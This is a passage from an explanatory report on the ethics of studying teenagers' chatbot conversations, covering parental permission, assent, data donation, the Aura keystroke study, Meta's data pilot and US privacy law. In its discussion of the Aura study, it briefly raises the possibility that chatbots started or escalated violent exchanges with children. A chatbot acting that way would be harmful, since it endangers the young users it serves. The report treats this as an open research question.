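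HIV research provides the clearest example of how a permission form can reveal private information. *Providing Unique Support for Health Study* (Arrington-Sanders, Hailey-Fair and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial for young Black and Latinx people aged 15 to 24 in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Washington. To qualify, participants must have been assigned male at birth and have had a male sexual partner in the past year. A form that accurately explained these criteria to the parents of a 16-year-old would reveal the teenager's sexual history. To avoid a similar problem among friends, the team kept sensitive details out of the electronic coupons that participants use to invite their peers.

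An independent advocate can take over some of a parent's role in research like this. The federal rules require one for children in state care when a study falls under section 46.406 or 46.407. The advocate must have suitable experience, act in the child's best interests throughout the study, and have no other connection with the research, the investigators or the organization that acts as guardian. HHS mentions social workers, counselors and members of a health advocacy office as possible choices, and one person can serve several children. In a chat log study, an advocate could go through the donation with the teenager beforehand and make sure they felt able to refuse. Some HIV researchers have used a simpler check. *Missing assent*, a 2026 review of HIV studies that enrolled people under 18, describes one study that accepted 14- to 17-year-olds only if they could correctly answer four questions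 about its procedures, risks and benefits within three attempts.

### What parents contribute

A parent often knows things that an advocate does not learn in an hour or two with the teenager and that a quiz about the study does not cover, such as that the teenager was in the hospital last spring or stops sleeping when upset. The parent can tell the researchers that this is a bad month for the teenager to reread conversations about self-harm. Screening questions can pick up some of this, but only if the teenager is willing to answer them.

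Parents also have legal responsibility for their children, and they will have to deal with the consequences if a study goes wrong. If a session distresses an adolescent, a parent is usually the one at home with them after the researcher ends the call. If the data leak, the parent may have to talk to the school or find a therapist. Parents who first learn about the study at that point could fairly object that nobody told them.

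A team that needs 600 participants has an interest in finding that 14-year-olds understand its study. Strode and Essack cite a warning that this self-interest could bias researchers who assess capacity themselves, and a recommendation that someone independent do it. Parents have no stake in the recruitment target. Some parents also object in principle to laws that let minors make medical decisions alone, and Ruiz-Canela and colleagues take this objection seriously enough to recommend extra scrutiny where adolescents' autonomy is controversial.

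These arguments depend on the parent being well informed and on the teenager's side. Many parents don't know that their child uses a companion chatbot, and the conversations may be about the parents themselves. But most teenagers are not in danger from their parents, and a full chat log is far more revealing than a survey. It seems reasonable to require permission for studies that collect complete transcripts from a general sample, especially of younger teenagers, and to keep waivers for studies that collect much less or that recruit teenagers who could be harmed if their parents were asked.

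### Who is missing when parents must sign

Researchers distinguish between active permission, where a parent must return a signed form or otherwise say yes, and passive permission, where researchers inform parents and take silence as agreement. Passive permission is common in school surveys. Its weakness is that researchers can't tell a parent who never opened the letter from one who read it and approved. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues suggest asking for an acknowledgment of receipt or using certified mail. In the United States, Subpart D defines permission as a parent's agreement, and silence doesn't meet that definition, so a study covered by the subpart would need a waiver before relying on passive permission.

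American schools must also follow the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment. According to the Society for Adolescent Medicine's summary, schools need written parental permission before requiring pupils to take a survey that is funded by the Department of Education and covers any of eight topics, including mental health, sexual behavior and illegal acts. For surveys on these topics with other funding, schools need only notify parents and let them opt out. A survey about companion chatbots could easily touch on several of these topics.

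Requiring active parental permission lowers participation, and it affects some groups more than others. Chartier and colleagues, as cited by Ruiz-Canela and colleagues, found that significantly fewer students took part in a school depression screening program when parents had to give active permission, and that high-risk students were disproportionately among those lost. In an anonymous Brazilian study of condom use, only 19% of students responded, apparently because many wanted to sign for themselves on such a personal subject. Girls and public school students were more likely to return a guardian's consent, so both were overrepresented in the sample.

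Some school studies have achieved high response rates with active parental permission, but they had to work with principals, teachers, parents and students to do it. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues think the time and money this takes should be in proportion to the study's risks and benefits.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. A school has 1,000 pupils, 200 of whom are heavy users of companion chatbots. If researchers ask for active permission, the parents of 40% of the heavy users and 75% of the other pupils sign. If parents can opt out instead, the parents of 10% of the heavy users and 5% of the others do so.

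| | Heavy users | Other pupils | Total | Heavy users' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole school | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Active permission | 80 | 600 | 680 | 12% |
| Passive permission | 180 | 760 | 940 | 19% |

With active permission, the researchers would conclude that 12% of pupils were heavy users, when the true figure is 20%. In a district of 10,000 similar pupils, they would miss more than 800 heavy users. They would have little reason to suspect a problem from the 68% response rate, since many surveys have lower rates. The error arises because parents of heavy users signed less often than other parents. If 40% of parents in each group had signed, the sample would have shrunk to 400, but heavy users would still have made up 20% of it.

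Researchers could correct the estimate if they knew the true share of heavy users. They could find this out through a short anonymous survey of the whole school with passive permission, then request chat logs with active permission. In the example, each heavy user in the log study would then count as 2.5 pupils and each of the others as about 1.3. This would correct the proportions, but it would not make the 80 heavy users whose parents signed representative of the 120 whose parents didn't. The family circumstances that kept those 120 out of the study may also affect how they use chatbots.

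Parental involvement can also change what participants reveal. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which 8% reported suicidal thoughts when researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% did when told researchers would share information with parents. Parents can give permission without seeing their teenager's data, but teenagers may not believe this unless researchers tell them plainly.

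### Rules in other countries

In the United Kingdom, people under 16 can consent to medical treatment without a parent if they are mature enough, have received counseling and don't want to involve their parents. Whether they can consent to research on their own is less settled. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues report that the country's Central Office for Research Ethics Committees saw a profound difference between receiving treatment and joining a study, and regarded parental consent as an ethical requirement for research with minors, if not a legal one. But a report commissioned by the education department accepted that researchers should not seek an adult's permission in some circumstances. Both positions date from before 2013. The more recent British study of Instagram and TikTok donations asked guardians for permission only if the student was under 16.

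Canada's national research ethics policy, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, sets no general age of consent and focuses on whether the young person can understand the research. Quebec's Civil Code is more specific. For research that could interfere with a person's integrity, it normally requires the consent of a parent or tutor, but a minor of 14 or over can consent alone if the ethics committee finds that the risk is minimal and the circumstances justify it. The Toronto Teen Survey, which Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite as a good example, questioned about 1,200 people aged 13 to 17 about access to sexual health services. Its ethics board waived parental permission with the support of youth advisory committees, whose members expected that requiring it would significantly reduce participation.

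The European Union has no single age at which a minor can agree to take part in this kind of research, so the age depends on national law and local ethics committees. Researchers sometimes look to Article 8 of the GDPR, which lets children consent to data processing by online services from age 16 and allows member states to lower that age to 13. But the article applies only when an online service is offered directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal basis for using the data. A university study is not normally such a service, and it may rely on a different legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. More importantly, agreeing to have personal data processed is not the same as agreeing to be a research participant. A 14-year-old who can legally sign up for a chatbot alone may still need a parent's permission to donate the conversations. In Denmark, a group of researchers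 argued that adolescents of 15 or over should decide for themselves about studies relevant to them, provided that the authorities and school boards had approved the research.

South Africa has the strictest law of these countries. Its National Health Act requires a parent's or guardian's consent for health research with anyone under 18, without exception. *Enrolling Adolescents in Research on HIV and Other Sensitive Issues*, published before the Act took effect, warned that adolescent studies offering no treatment would also need a minister's consent.

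The national ethics guidelines that Strode and Essack reviewed nevertheless let committees waive parental consent. A teenager could consent alone if the nature of the study justified it, the risk was generally minimal, participants were mostly 16 or older, and the researchers had evidence that parents in the community accepted independent consent. Some committees followed the guidelines, reasoning that another section of the same Act lets them approve research that meets their ethical standards. Others applied the ban, so a study's chances of approval depended on which committee received it. Strode and Essack note that the problem affects even fairly harmless online research, such as a study of how long children spend on their phones each day.

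They want the law to allow waivers in principle and leave the details to ethics guidelines. They would also drop the requirement for community support, partly because nobody has explained how it should work for participants recruited online. A companion chatbot's users may live in every province and never have met, so it is hard to see who could speak for their parents.

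## The teenager's own agreement

Researchers normally need a teenager's assent as well as a parent's permission, and if a committee has waived permission, assent is the only agreement they get. Assent is valid only if the teenager understands what the researchers will do with the conversations and is free to refuse. A refusal must stand even if a parent has said yes. San Diego State University's *Assent Form Example*, for a study of social media use at ages 12 to 17, includes the line "Even if your parent or guardian says 'yes,' you can still say no." Federal rules let a committee dispense with assent in a few situations, for example when a study offers a child an important treatment not available elsewhere, which a study of chat logs is unlikely to do.

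The rules leave most of the details to researchers and committees. *Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information* points out that the rules don't specify what researchers must tell the child, or require them to check that the child understood it. Of the 65 HIV studies that *Missing assent* reviewed, only 13 reported a separate assent process for minors, and 51 did not distinguish between minors and adults in their consent process. Some research teams may have done more than they reported.

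### The age at which adolescents can decide

*Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* reports some of the most direct measurements of children's capacity to decide about research. The sample was 161 patients aged 6 to 18 at Dutch hospitals who were eligible for real studies, mostly randomized trials. Researchers interviewed each patient for 15 to 20 minutes using the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research. The interviewer explains the study and then scores the patient on four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating what taking part would mean for them, reasoning about the decision, and expressing a choice.

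In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) compared children's scores with experts' judgments of the same children. Patients aged 11.2 and over were generally competent to decide, while those aged 9.6 and under were not. Age explained most of the variation, followed by intelligence. The risk and complexity of the decision made no clear difference.

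That threshold is well below the age of 14 that the Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine uses. It comes from a single sample, and Hein and colleagues want the result replicated. They recommend requiring both the child and the parents to consent from age 12 until adulthood, with individual assessments for children between 10 and 12.

Some researchers already assess teenagers individually. In *Ethical Processes and Dilemmas during Research with Youth on Cyber-Risk*, Cavanagh, Adorjan and Ricciardelli (2025) describe planning to interview 13- to 19-year-olds in Canada about online life. When community organizations referred some 12-year-olds, the team screened them for capacity and let them take part.

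A common objection is that a calm interview overstates how well adolescents decide under pressure or when offered a reward. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* cites a study of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, suggesting that adolescents reason as well as adults by about 16, but that impulse control, planning ahead and resistance to peer influence do not mature until the twenties. A 15-year-old who does well in the interview might therefore choose differently with friends watching.

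Hein and colleagues reply that decisions about research are usually calm, because families receive information and have time to think and talk it over. That is a fair description of a hospital trial, but it is less accurate when a teenager taps on an advertisement at midnight and can earn a gift card by uploading a file the same night. Researchers control most of those conditions, however. They can separate the invitation from the upload by several days, which seems a better answer to the objection than excluding everyone under 18.

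### What teenagers understand, and what they miss

A teenager who is capable of understanding a study may still not have understood it. *Improving assent in health research* (Soll, Guraiib and colleagues, 2020) reviews 19 studies (2,805 participants) of ways to improve minors' understanding. The table shows four randomized trials from the review, all of which included adolescents.

| Participants | Change to the assent process | Correct answers, standard process | Correct answers, changed process |
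|---|---|---|---|
| 568 gay or bisexual boys aged 14–17, online survey | Had to answer two or seven questions correctly | 63% | 92.5% (two), 93% (seven) |
| 187 people aged 15–19, simulated HIV vaccine study | Simpler text with illustrations | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| 135 clinic patients aged 10–17, general information on trials | Interactive tablet program | 49.2% | 64.7% |
| 120 adolescents aged 15–17, simulated HIV vaccine trial | Questions on paper, or online with videos | 74.8% | 81.8% (paper), 78.1% (online); not significant |

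The large gain among the 568 boys is partly an artifact, because the final test repeated the questions they had already had to answer correctly. Significantly fewer boys completed the assent process when they had to answer these questions. Still, two questions worked about as well as seven, so a short quiz may be enough. Asking teenagers whether they understand is a poor substitute, because children overestimated how much they had understood in two of the trials that Soll and colleagues reviewed.

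A written explanation of confidentiality does not always reassure teenagers. *Adolescents' Experiences of Participating in Sensitive Research*, a review of interview studies, found that participants kept worrying about confidentiality even though their information sheets had covered it, and that some didn't know whether they could skip questions or stop.

An assent form for a chat log study should therefore explain confidentiality and data protection near the top, in concrete terms, and any quiz should test both. A good model is Brown University's orientation for a study in which young people upload images of alcohol content. It lists the people the researchers will never share information with, including parents, friends, classmates and the school. The two exceptions are if the participant reports intending to harm themselves or someone else, or reports drinking dangerously.

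Those exceptions would need different wording for chat logs, because a teenager who donates a year of conversations doesn't "report" anything. A researcher may find a passage the teenager wrote months earlier, so the form has to explain that old text can also lead the researcher to contact someone.

In *Repetitive negative thinking in adolescence*, an online study of people aged 10 to 18, every adolescent had to answer three comprehension questions correctly. The questions are named after Gillick, the English court case on when people under 16 can consent to medical treatment. Only the 10- to 14-year-olds also needed a parent's consent.

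Researchers can also use the questions to correct misunderstandings. The trial protocol in *Youth-Centered Mobile Intervention (Next4You) to Promote Healthy Relationships and Sexual Wellness* gives 16- and 17-year-olds three multiple-choice questions and a clarifying message after each wrong answer. Participants can then agree, decline or ask to talk to a member of the team before deciding. In studies of chat logs, it makes sense to explain mistakes first and exclude only teenagers who remain confused, because a strict pass mark would remove weaker readers from the sample.

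### Conversations the teenager has forgotten

A teenager who agrees to donate last year's chat logs may be sharing things they don't remember writing, even if they understand the study perfectly. Survey participants, by contrast, can see each question before they answer it.

The obvious remedy is to let teenagers preview their data before they make the final decision. The Illinois team and the British Instagram and TikTok study both let young people look through their material and hold some back, so a preview is feasible, but researchers don't know how much it improves the decision. None of the 19 studies in Soll and colleagues' review tested a preview, and the donation studies did not compare donors who had one with donors who didn't.

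A preview also has to be manageable, because reading dozens of long role-plays in full could take many hours. Software on the teenager's device could list the conversations by date and length and let the teenager search for a name, a school or a word they would rather not share. They could then read only the conversations that worry them and withhold any month they remember as bad.

### What a model could infer

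Teenagers may judge the risk by what they typed, but a language model could also infer things they never mentioned. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how unexpected these inferences can be. It presents a game in which three to five middle school pupils chat anonymously with an equal number of AI impostors, each imitating one of the pupils, and vote on who is not human. Before the second day of play at a summer camp, the pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favorite topics, and the impostors then used their answers.

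Several pupils were unsettled when an AI impostor said things that weren't on their worksheet. "I got really scared because we never taught it that," one said of a slang phrase. Another noticed that the AI claimed to like chess, which the pupil had never mentioned. These may have been lucky guesses, since any model can produce common teenage slang, but the pupils had not expected them. When asked about sharing information with AI companies, one pupil was unconcerned because "I don't have that much information."

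Researchers could show teenagers an invented conversation and a list of what software guesses about its author, such as age, family situation or state of mind, and then ask them a question about it. Nobody seems to have tested this as part of assent. The impostor game offers only weak support, because average concern about privacy rose by less than 0.2 of a point on each of three scales, among just 12 or 13 pupils, and there was no comparison group.

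Genetic research has a similar problem, because a stored sample can later reveal things its donor did not know. Soll and colleagues describe a study of 76 adolescents aged 14 to 17 in which researchers added information about seven risks of donating to a biobank. Understanding improved among patients with a substance use disorder but not among healthy adolescents. Longer lists of risks may therefore do little to improve many teenagers' understanding, which is a reason to try a demonstration.

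### Payment

A gift card can compensate a teenager for an hour's work, but a large enough reward may persuade them to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. In an extreme example, starting in 2009, researchers on the BlackBerry Project at the University of Texas at Dallas gave teenagers smartphones with unlimited texting and data, and archived every text, email and instant message. By 2012 the project covered about 175 teenagers. Zimmer (2012), in *Research Ethics and the Blackberry Project*, argued that a free phone and service plan might amount to undue influence, especially because 11% of the families had incomes below $25,000.

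Small payments can also create pressure, depending on the conditions attached. An information sheet from the University of Rochester (2024) offers the family a $10 gift card, given to the parent, if both the teenager and the parent complete surveys. This is probably harmless for a survey, but in a study of chat logs it would give the parent a reason to be annoyed if the teenager refuses.

The British donation study avoided this by giving students vouchers whether or not they donated. It did not compare this arrangement with any other, so it can't show how much difference it made. A team could easily test this by randomly assigning participants to be paid either for attending or for donating, then comparing how many conversations each group holds back. An ethics committee might reasonably object to paying participants for donating if the amount were large.

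### A parent in the room

The University of Virginia's *Model Minor Informed Assent Agreement 13-17* (2025) opens with a request that teenagers read the form with their parents before deciding. This is good advice for most studies, but in a study of companion chatbots, a parent could be sitting next to a teenager who wants to ask whether the researchers will read the romantic role-play.

Pressure on teenagers to enroll is fairly common even in ordinary clinical research. *Assent in research* (2014) describes interviews with 177 pairs of parents and 13- to 17-year-olds who had joined studies. About 25% of the teenagers reported such pressure, from doctors, nurses and research teams as well as relatives. Because all of them had enrolled, the interviews cannot show how many teenagers felt pressure to stay out. *Ethical issues in vaccine trial participation by adolescents* reports that some girls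 in a Tanzanian trial said they followed their parents' wishes because they lived in their parents' home.

Of these remedies, researchers have tested only a private session in a randomized trial. In *A randomized study of a method for optimizing adolescent assent*, Annett, Brody and colleagues (2017) assigned 64 pairs of adolescents and parents in an asthma trial to go through the assent process together or in separate rooms. Separation improved knowledge of the risks and benefits among older adolescents and their parents, but not among younger adolescents or their parents. Annett and colleagues suggest that when the two sit together, each may rely on the other to pay attention.

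Separating teenagers from their parents made no difference to anyone's willingness to take part, which should reassure researchers who worry about losing participants. The trial therefore offers no evidence that a private session makes it easier to refuse, although teenagers have much less to hide from a parent in an asthma trial than in a study of their chat logs.

Most of the teenagers in *Assent in research* wanted their parents' input, so the private session should come after the family has had a chance to talk. The teenager should also be able to decline later by pressing a button, rather than having to refuse in person, so that pressure from the researcher doesn't replace pressure from the parents.

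### Collection that continues after everyone has forgotten it

Some studies keep collecting data after a teenager agrees to take part, for example through a browser extension or keyboard, whereas a donated file ends at the date of the export. A teenager who agreed in September may not be thinking about the study when writing to a chatbot in February. Soll and colleagues cite a report that about half of young patients did not remember, a few months after enrolling, that their treatment was part of research.

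The BlackBerry Project asked teenagers and parents to sign detailed forms every year. Between signings, the lead researcher, Marion Underwood, wanted the teenagers to act naturally. "We don't do anything to draw attention to our monitoring," she told a journalist.

Zimmer objected that if a reminder about the study would make teenagers censor themselves, they do care about their privacy. A reader of Zimmer's article replied that prompting people can create a new worry. Both may be right, but the uncertainty is a reason to remind them. Researchers who depend on participants forgetting about the study no longer have much of an agreement, even if the data are more natural.

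Asking for a signature once a year seems too infrequent for someone who is 14 at the start and 15 at the end. Researchers could send a monthly message with the number of conversations they have received and a link to leave the study. A pause button would let the teenager keep a bad week private without leaving. The software should discard what they write during the pause and record only how long it lasted, so researchers know about the gap. None of the studies that Soll and colleagues reviewed tested reminders or a pause button. Teenagers would probably welcome both, since those in the Oxford focus groups reported in *Better Design, Better Engagement, Better Data* wanted choice and control throughout a study.

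Researchers also need to ask teenagers again before using their data for a new purpose. *Governing Ethical Tensions in Youth Digital Mental Health Research*, by Ørjasæter, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, describes a Norwegian project that collects recovery stories from people aged 16 to 30 and turns some of them into games and digital support. During ethical review, the team limited participants' consent to the first phase of research because nobody could describe the later uses in advance. A team studying chat logs could likewise ask for assent to one analysis, then ask again before using the conversations to train a model. Teenagers also need to know before uploading their data whether they can withdraw it later.

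### When one person in a conversation has not agreed

The impostor game, which Schumacher and colleagues ran at an after-school event and a summer camp, raised a different problem because several children wrote in the same chat and some lacked their own assent or a parent's consent. The researchers replaced each message from those children with "[NON-CONSENTING]". Others can still see where those messages came in the chat but can't read them.

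The method would suit group chats that include a chatbot, or an account that a teenager shares with a sibling. But masking a message may not hide what it said, because other people's replies often repeat what they are answering, and a chatbot's replies do so constantly. In the game, each impostor also drew on one child's name, hobbies and writing style, so masking the child's own messages would not necessarily remove the child from the transcript. A team that uses a marker also needs to check the replies and mask any that reveal the missing message.

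### An illustrative sequence for a 15-year-old

The following sequence is an illustration, not an established standard. In the hypothetical study, a 15-year-old donates past conversations with a companion chatbot and can also choose to share new ones for six months. A parent has already given permission, knowing that the teenager can still refuse without explaining why.

1. **Day 1.** The researchers send the teenager a one-page explanation and a short video. They ask for no data, and suggest talking it over with a parent or another trusted adult.
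2. **Day 4.** A researcher calls the teenager, who takes the call alone. The researcher explains who will read the conversations, what would lead the team to tell someone else, and how it protects the data.
3. **Same call.** The teenager answers four questions: when would the researchers break confidentiality, who can see the data, could software work out things you never wrote, and what happens if your parent says yes and you say no? The researcher explains any wrong answer and asks again. If the teenager is still confused, the researcher offers another call before going further.
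4. **Same call.** The teenager exports the file and previews it on their own device, with a search box and a button to remove any conversation. Nothing leaves the device.
5. **End of the call.** The teenager receives the full payment.
6. **Day 7.** A message offers three choices: share, don't share, or talk to someone first. If the teenager doesn't reply, the researchers treat that as a no.
7. **Separate question.** Only a teenager who has chosen to share sees the option to share new conversations. Those who accept get a monthly reminder and a pause button, and collection stops after three months unless they agree again.

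The process would take perhaps 90 minutes of the teenager's time, and every step gives them another chance to drop out. Some would leave because they had decided against sharing, which the delay is meant to allow, and others because they were bored or had lost the link. Researchers could ask those who leave for an optional one-word reason. They could also randomly vary one step at a time, such as the preview or the three-day wait, and ask donors a month later what they remember sharing and whether they regret it.

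## Research on conversations that companies already hold

Asking teenagers for their conversations one at a time is slow, and some drop out at every step. Researchers can avoid this through secondary use, research on data first collected for another purpose. A study of records that a company already holds can cover thousands of young people at once, but most of them will probably never know they were included.

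The keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues shows that researchers can learn a lot from data that companies already hold, and that the young people may have little say in whether it is used.

### How the Aura study worked

Aura's monitoring app cost parents between $5 and $16 a month during the study, which ran from January to September 2025. Of the 3,363 users, 2,318 were aged 13 to 17 and 818 were younger, according to the birth years their parents had entered. The other 227 had no recorded age.

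The team listed 88 AI apps, using app store descriptions and the apps in users' records. It left out apps such as Snapchat, where the chatbot is one feature among many. The study also excluded voice conversations and chatbots opened in a web browser.

Use was very uneven. The typical user appeared on four of the study's 273 days, but one appeared on 247. Half of the user-app-days (one user's typing in one app on one day) had six messages or fewer, while the average was about 45.

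Researchers first read some of the text and developed 11 themes. Two people then labeled a sample of records, with average agreement of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After settling their disagreements, the team tested a language model against 360 of these records. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, and the team then used it to label the whole dataset. A day counted toward a theme if even one sentence in a long chat fit it.

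### What young people typed

For each theme, the table gives the percentage of users with whom it ever came up and the percentage of days on which it came up, because the two can differ greatly. The table leaves out days with only a greeting or nothing of substance.

| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI as a tool | 83% | 62% |
| Friend-like conversation | 25% | 6% |
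| Violence | 21% | 15% |
| Role-play that was neither romantic nor sexual | 18% | 9% |
| Sexual role-play | 16% | 15% |
| Sexual content, requested as information or material | 16% | 3% |
| Practicing social situations | 15% | 3% |
| Romantic role-play | 15% | 8% |
| Support with sadness, worry or loneliness | 12% | 3% |
| Support with anger or frustration | 8% | 1% |

A quarter of users had at least one friend-like conversation, but they had these conversations on only about three days each, on average. Most young people in the sample never engaged in sexual role-play, but the 544 users who did averaged nearly 12 days of it, and many returned to it repeatedly.

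Two of the labels are broader than they sound. "Violence" includes fighting in an invented story, and "sexual content" covers anything from a question about sexual health to a request for explicit images. A school board that read only the headline percentages could easily misunderstand both.

Users typed the most words on days when their conversations included violence, followed by days with sexual role-play. Maheux and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement. That may be right, but any given theme is also more likely to come up on days when users type more, so the word counts can't show that violent conversations keep young people typing.

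The differences by age were large. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 80% of user-app-days involved using AI as a tool, 6% to 8% involved violence, and 2% to 8% involved sexual or romantic role-play. In the age groups under 12, the shares were 47% to 53% for tool use, 15% to 24% for violence, and 11% to 19% for sexual or romantic role-play. The under-12 figures come from 429 users, so a few very active children could account for much of them.

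Users turned to companion apps mostly for role-play, but some also used general-purpose products this way. More than 450 users treated ChatGPT as a friend at some point, and more than 100 used it for romantic role-play.

### How far to trust the results

The recorded ages are doubtful, especially for the youngest users. Eight users had a recorded age of 1. Some parents must have entered the wrong year, and some families probably shared a device. If an older brother used a tablet registered to a 9-year-old, the study would have attributed his role-play to the 9-year-old. Such errors would make younger children's use look more like that of older people, and could explain part of the result about sexual role-play.

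Parents also monitor children of different ages for different reasons. Maheux and colleagues suggest that parents may give a younger child a monitoring app because the child already takes risks, and that older teenagers are better at avoiding detection, for example by using a friend's phone. Either effect would make the gap between the age groups look wider.

Maheux and colleagues think their figures probably understate risky use among American children generally, because these families supervise more than most and users could switch off the keyboard before an explicit conversation. But parents may also pay for monitoring because they are already worried about their child, which would raise the figures. The team knew only the users' ages, so it could not check which effect was larger.

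The missing chatbot replies affect the interpretation most. The paper raises the possibility that chatbots started or escalated some of the violent exchanges, but researchers can't determine this from the keystrokes alone. If chatbots did, the products would need to change, whereas a child who sought out violence might need a different response.

Six of the nine authors work for Aura, and two of those six own shares in it. Aura sells protection against the kind of risk the study describes, so it has a commercial interest in findings that worry parents. The paper discloses all of this. Other researchers can request the aggregate figures, but the raw text isn't public, for good privacy reasons, so outsiders can't easily check the labels.

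### Who agreed to the Aura study

Parents who registered for Aura accepted its terms and privacy policy. These required the adult installing the app to confirm that they were the child's legal guardian, and stated that de-identified, aggregated information might be used for research. WCG, a commercial ethics committee, then approved a waiver of consent.

Maheux and colleagues also call the committee's decision an "exemption determination" and date it to July 10, 2024, about six months before the first data in the study. Normally, an exemption frees a study from most of the federal requirements, while a waiver removes only the need for consent. The paper does not explain the committee's reasoning or describe a separate step in which the children agreed to research.

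There is a good case for studying conversations that companies already hold. The Illinois team asked people individually and got 11 donors, while Aura's records covered more than 3,000 young people. No one chose which conversations to share, so embarrassing ones were not left out at that stage. The dataset contained no direct identifiers, so asking each child for assent would have meant linking the records to families again. Aura's product was already collecting the text, so the study added less risk than new data collection would have. Maheux and colleagues point out that AI companies can probably see similar patterns in their own data. If nobody else studies such records, the public has to rely on what the companies choose to release.

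One of these advantages, that nobody volunteered for the study, is smaller than it looks. The sample was already self-selected, because families chose to pay for the app and users chose whether to keep the keyboard on.

The objection is that a child may not have known about the research at all. Maheux and colleagues describe the option to turn the keyboard on or off as a way to maximize participants' agency and privacy, and it does give users some control over what Aura records. But someone can know that a keyboard records their typing without knowing that researchers may study what they type, and leaving the keyboard on is not the affirmative agreement that assent requires.

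The adult who accepted the terms had also decided to monitor the child. Parental permission is supposed to protect a child's interests in research, and one of a teenager's main interests here is privacy, including from parents. A parent who has just bought a monitoring app is poorly placed to represent that interest, even if they had good reasons for buying it. The paper doesn't describe any point at which a 15-year-old could have accepted the monitoring but refused the research.

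It is also unclear how many parents would have understood what "aggregated" allowed. A parent who noticed the research clause might reasonably have expected it to cover only totals. The published results are aggregated, and the team invented its example quotations to avoid printing anyone's words. But to produce those results, people had to read individual records, each containing what one user had typed into one app that day.

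The approach is fairly easy to defend for counting which apps children use and how often, but harder to defend when people read what the children wrote. Aura could make this easier to defend by showing a short notice on the child's own keyboard, in language suited to the child's age, with a switch that turns off research use but leaves the parent's monitoring as it is. Some children would turn off research use, probably including some with the most to hide. The company could report how many did so at each age, which would give readers a rough idea of what was missing.

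### Meta's program with the Center for Open Science

Meta, which owns Instagram, asked for agreement from both parents and teenagers in a pilot program with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research. The Center for Open Science's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being*, from 2024, sets out the process:

1. Researchers propose a study of social or emotional health. An academic board and outside reviewers judge the question and methods before data collection starts, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.
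2. The researchers get approval from an ethics committee, recruit their own participants and obtain consent.
3. Each participant uses a tool from Meta to authorize the company to share specified data from their Instagram account.
4. Meta provides up to 30 days of data, from before or after the authorization. Researchers who want more have to go back and ask the participant again.
5. The researchers combine the Instagram data with their own surveys or other measurements.

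The Center for Open Science's *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* lists four studies, at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and Adelaide. Meta funded the center's work on the pilot but had no part in choosing the studies. It did decide which of the requested data it could provide, without seeing the researchers' names or hypotheses.

Meta's guide for participants treats a parent and a teenager aged 13 to 17 as having each consented. Either can withdraw by email, and Meta then deletes its copy of the study data within 30 days. It can't delete data it has already sent to the researchers, so a teenager who wants everything removed has to contact them as well. The researchers can normally use the data for up to 15 months, and after publication other researchers can use it for up to three years to check the findings.

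Parents can ask Meta for a copy of their teenager's study data only in Florida and Texas. Elsewhere, they can withdraw permission, which leads Meta to delete its copy, but they can't use the study to look at the teenager's activity. Other research teams could usefully adopt this arrangement, since it lets parents stop the research without giving them a new way to monitor their teenager.

Through the program, researchers could request information such as when participants used Instagram, how often they posted and how many accounts they followed, but not the text or images of posts, comments or messages. This is a weakness for anyone studying conversations. Meta therefore required two agreements even to share timestamps and counts, while the Aura study analyzed the text itself on the basis of terms a parent had accepted. Part of this difference is easy to justify, because Meta's partners linked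 each person's records to that person's survey answers and the Aura team did not.

A chatbot company could use the same procedure to share chat logs. The 30-day limit would suit teenagers particularly well, because getting more data would require them to agree again. Fewer teenagers would take part than in a study like Aura's, and those who did would differ from those who didn't. But the company already holds records for all its users, so it could publish a simple comparison between the teenagers who agreed to share their logs and its other teenage users, showing, for example, how often each group used the product and at what times of day. Researchers who collect donated data can rarely make such a comparison.

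### Which privacy rules bind the companies

Privacy law applies to a company even when it doesn't need an ethics committee's approval. In the United States, the main federal law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It covers commercial online services that are aimed at children under 13 or that know a user is under 13. These services must notify a parent and get verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal information.

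Both state attorneys general and the federal government can enforce the law. Gibson Dunn's *Balancing Support for Federal Frameworks with Enforcement Autonomy* (2025) describes a complaint in which Michigan accused a streaming platform of collecting children's voice recordings, locations and browsing histories without adequate notice or verifiable parental consent.

Changes to the COPPA rules that took effect on June 23, 2025 require separate consent for sharing data with third parties, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. A chatbot company would therefore probably need parents' specific consent, in addition to their agreement to the account, before giving a university identifiable chat logs from 11-year-olds.

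COPPA has two gaps for research with adolescents. It lets the parent alone decide, so a company can comply fully without asking the child. It also covers only children under 13, so most of the young people in the Aura study were too old for it.

The rules for teenagers' data depend largely on the state. In Texas, the SCOPE Act prohibits digital services from sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's or guardian's permission, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI*. The investigations covered Character.AI and 14 other companies.

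Companies also reuse conversations to develop their products, which raises much the same question as secondary use in research. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* reports Kentucky's allegation that the company retroactively repurposed user data to refine its language model and concealed facts about its use of children's data. Kentucky also alleged that the company failed to obtain parental consent under the state's privacy law. A university team that wanted to reuse the same conversations would normally have to justify doing so to an ethics committee first.

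Beyond these laws, a company's promises matter because state consumer protection laws prohibit deceptive practices. A privacy policy can be the main protection for a 16-year-old's chat log. In late 2026, the Character.AI bankruptcy tested how well such a policy protects users when the company runs out of money.

### The Character.AI sale

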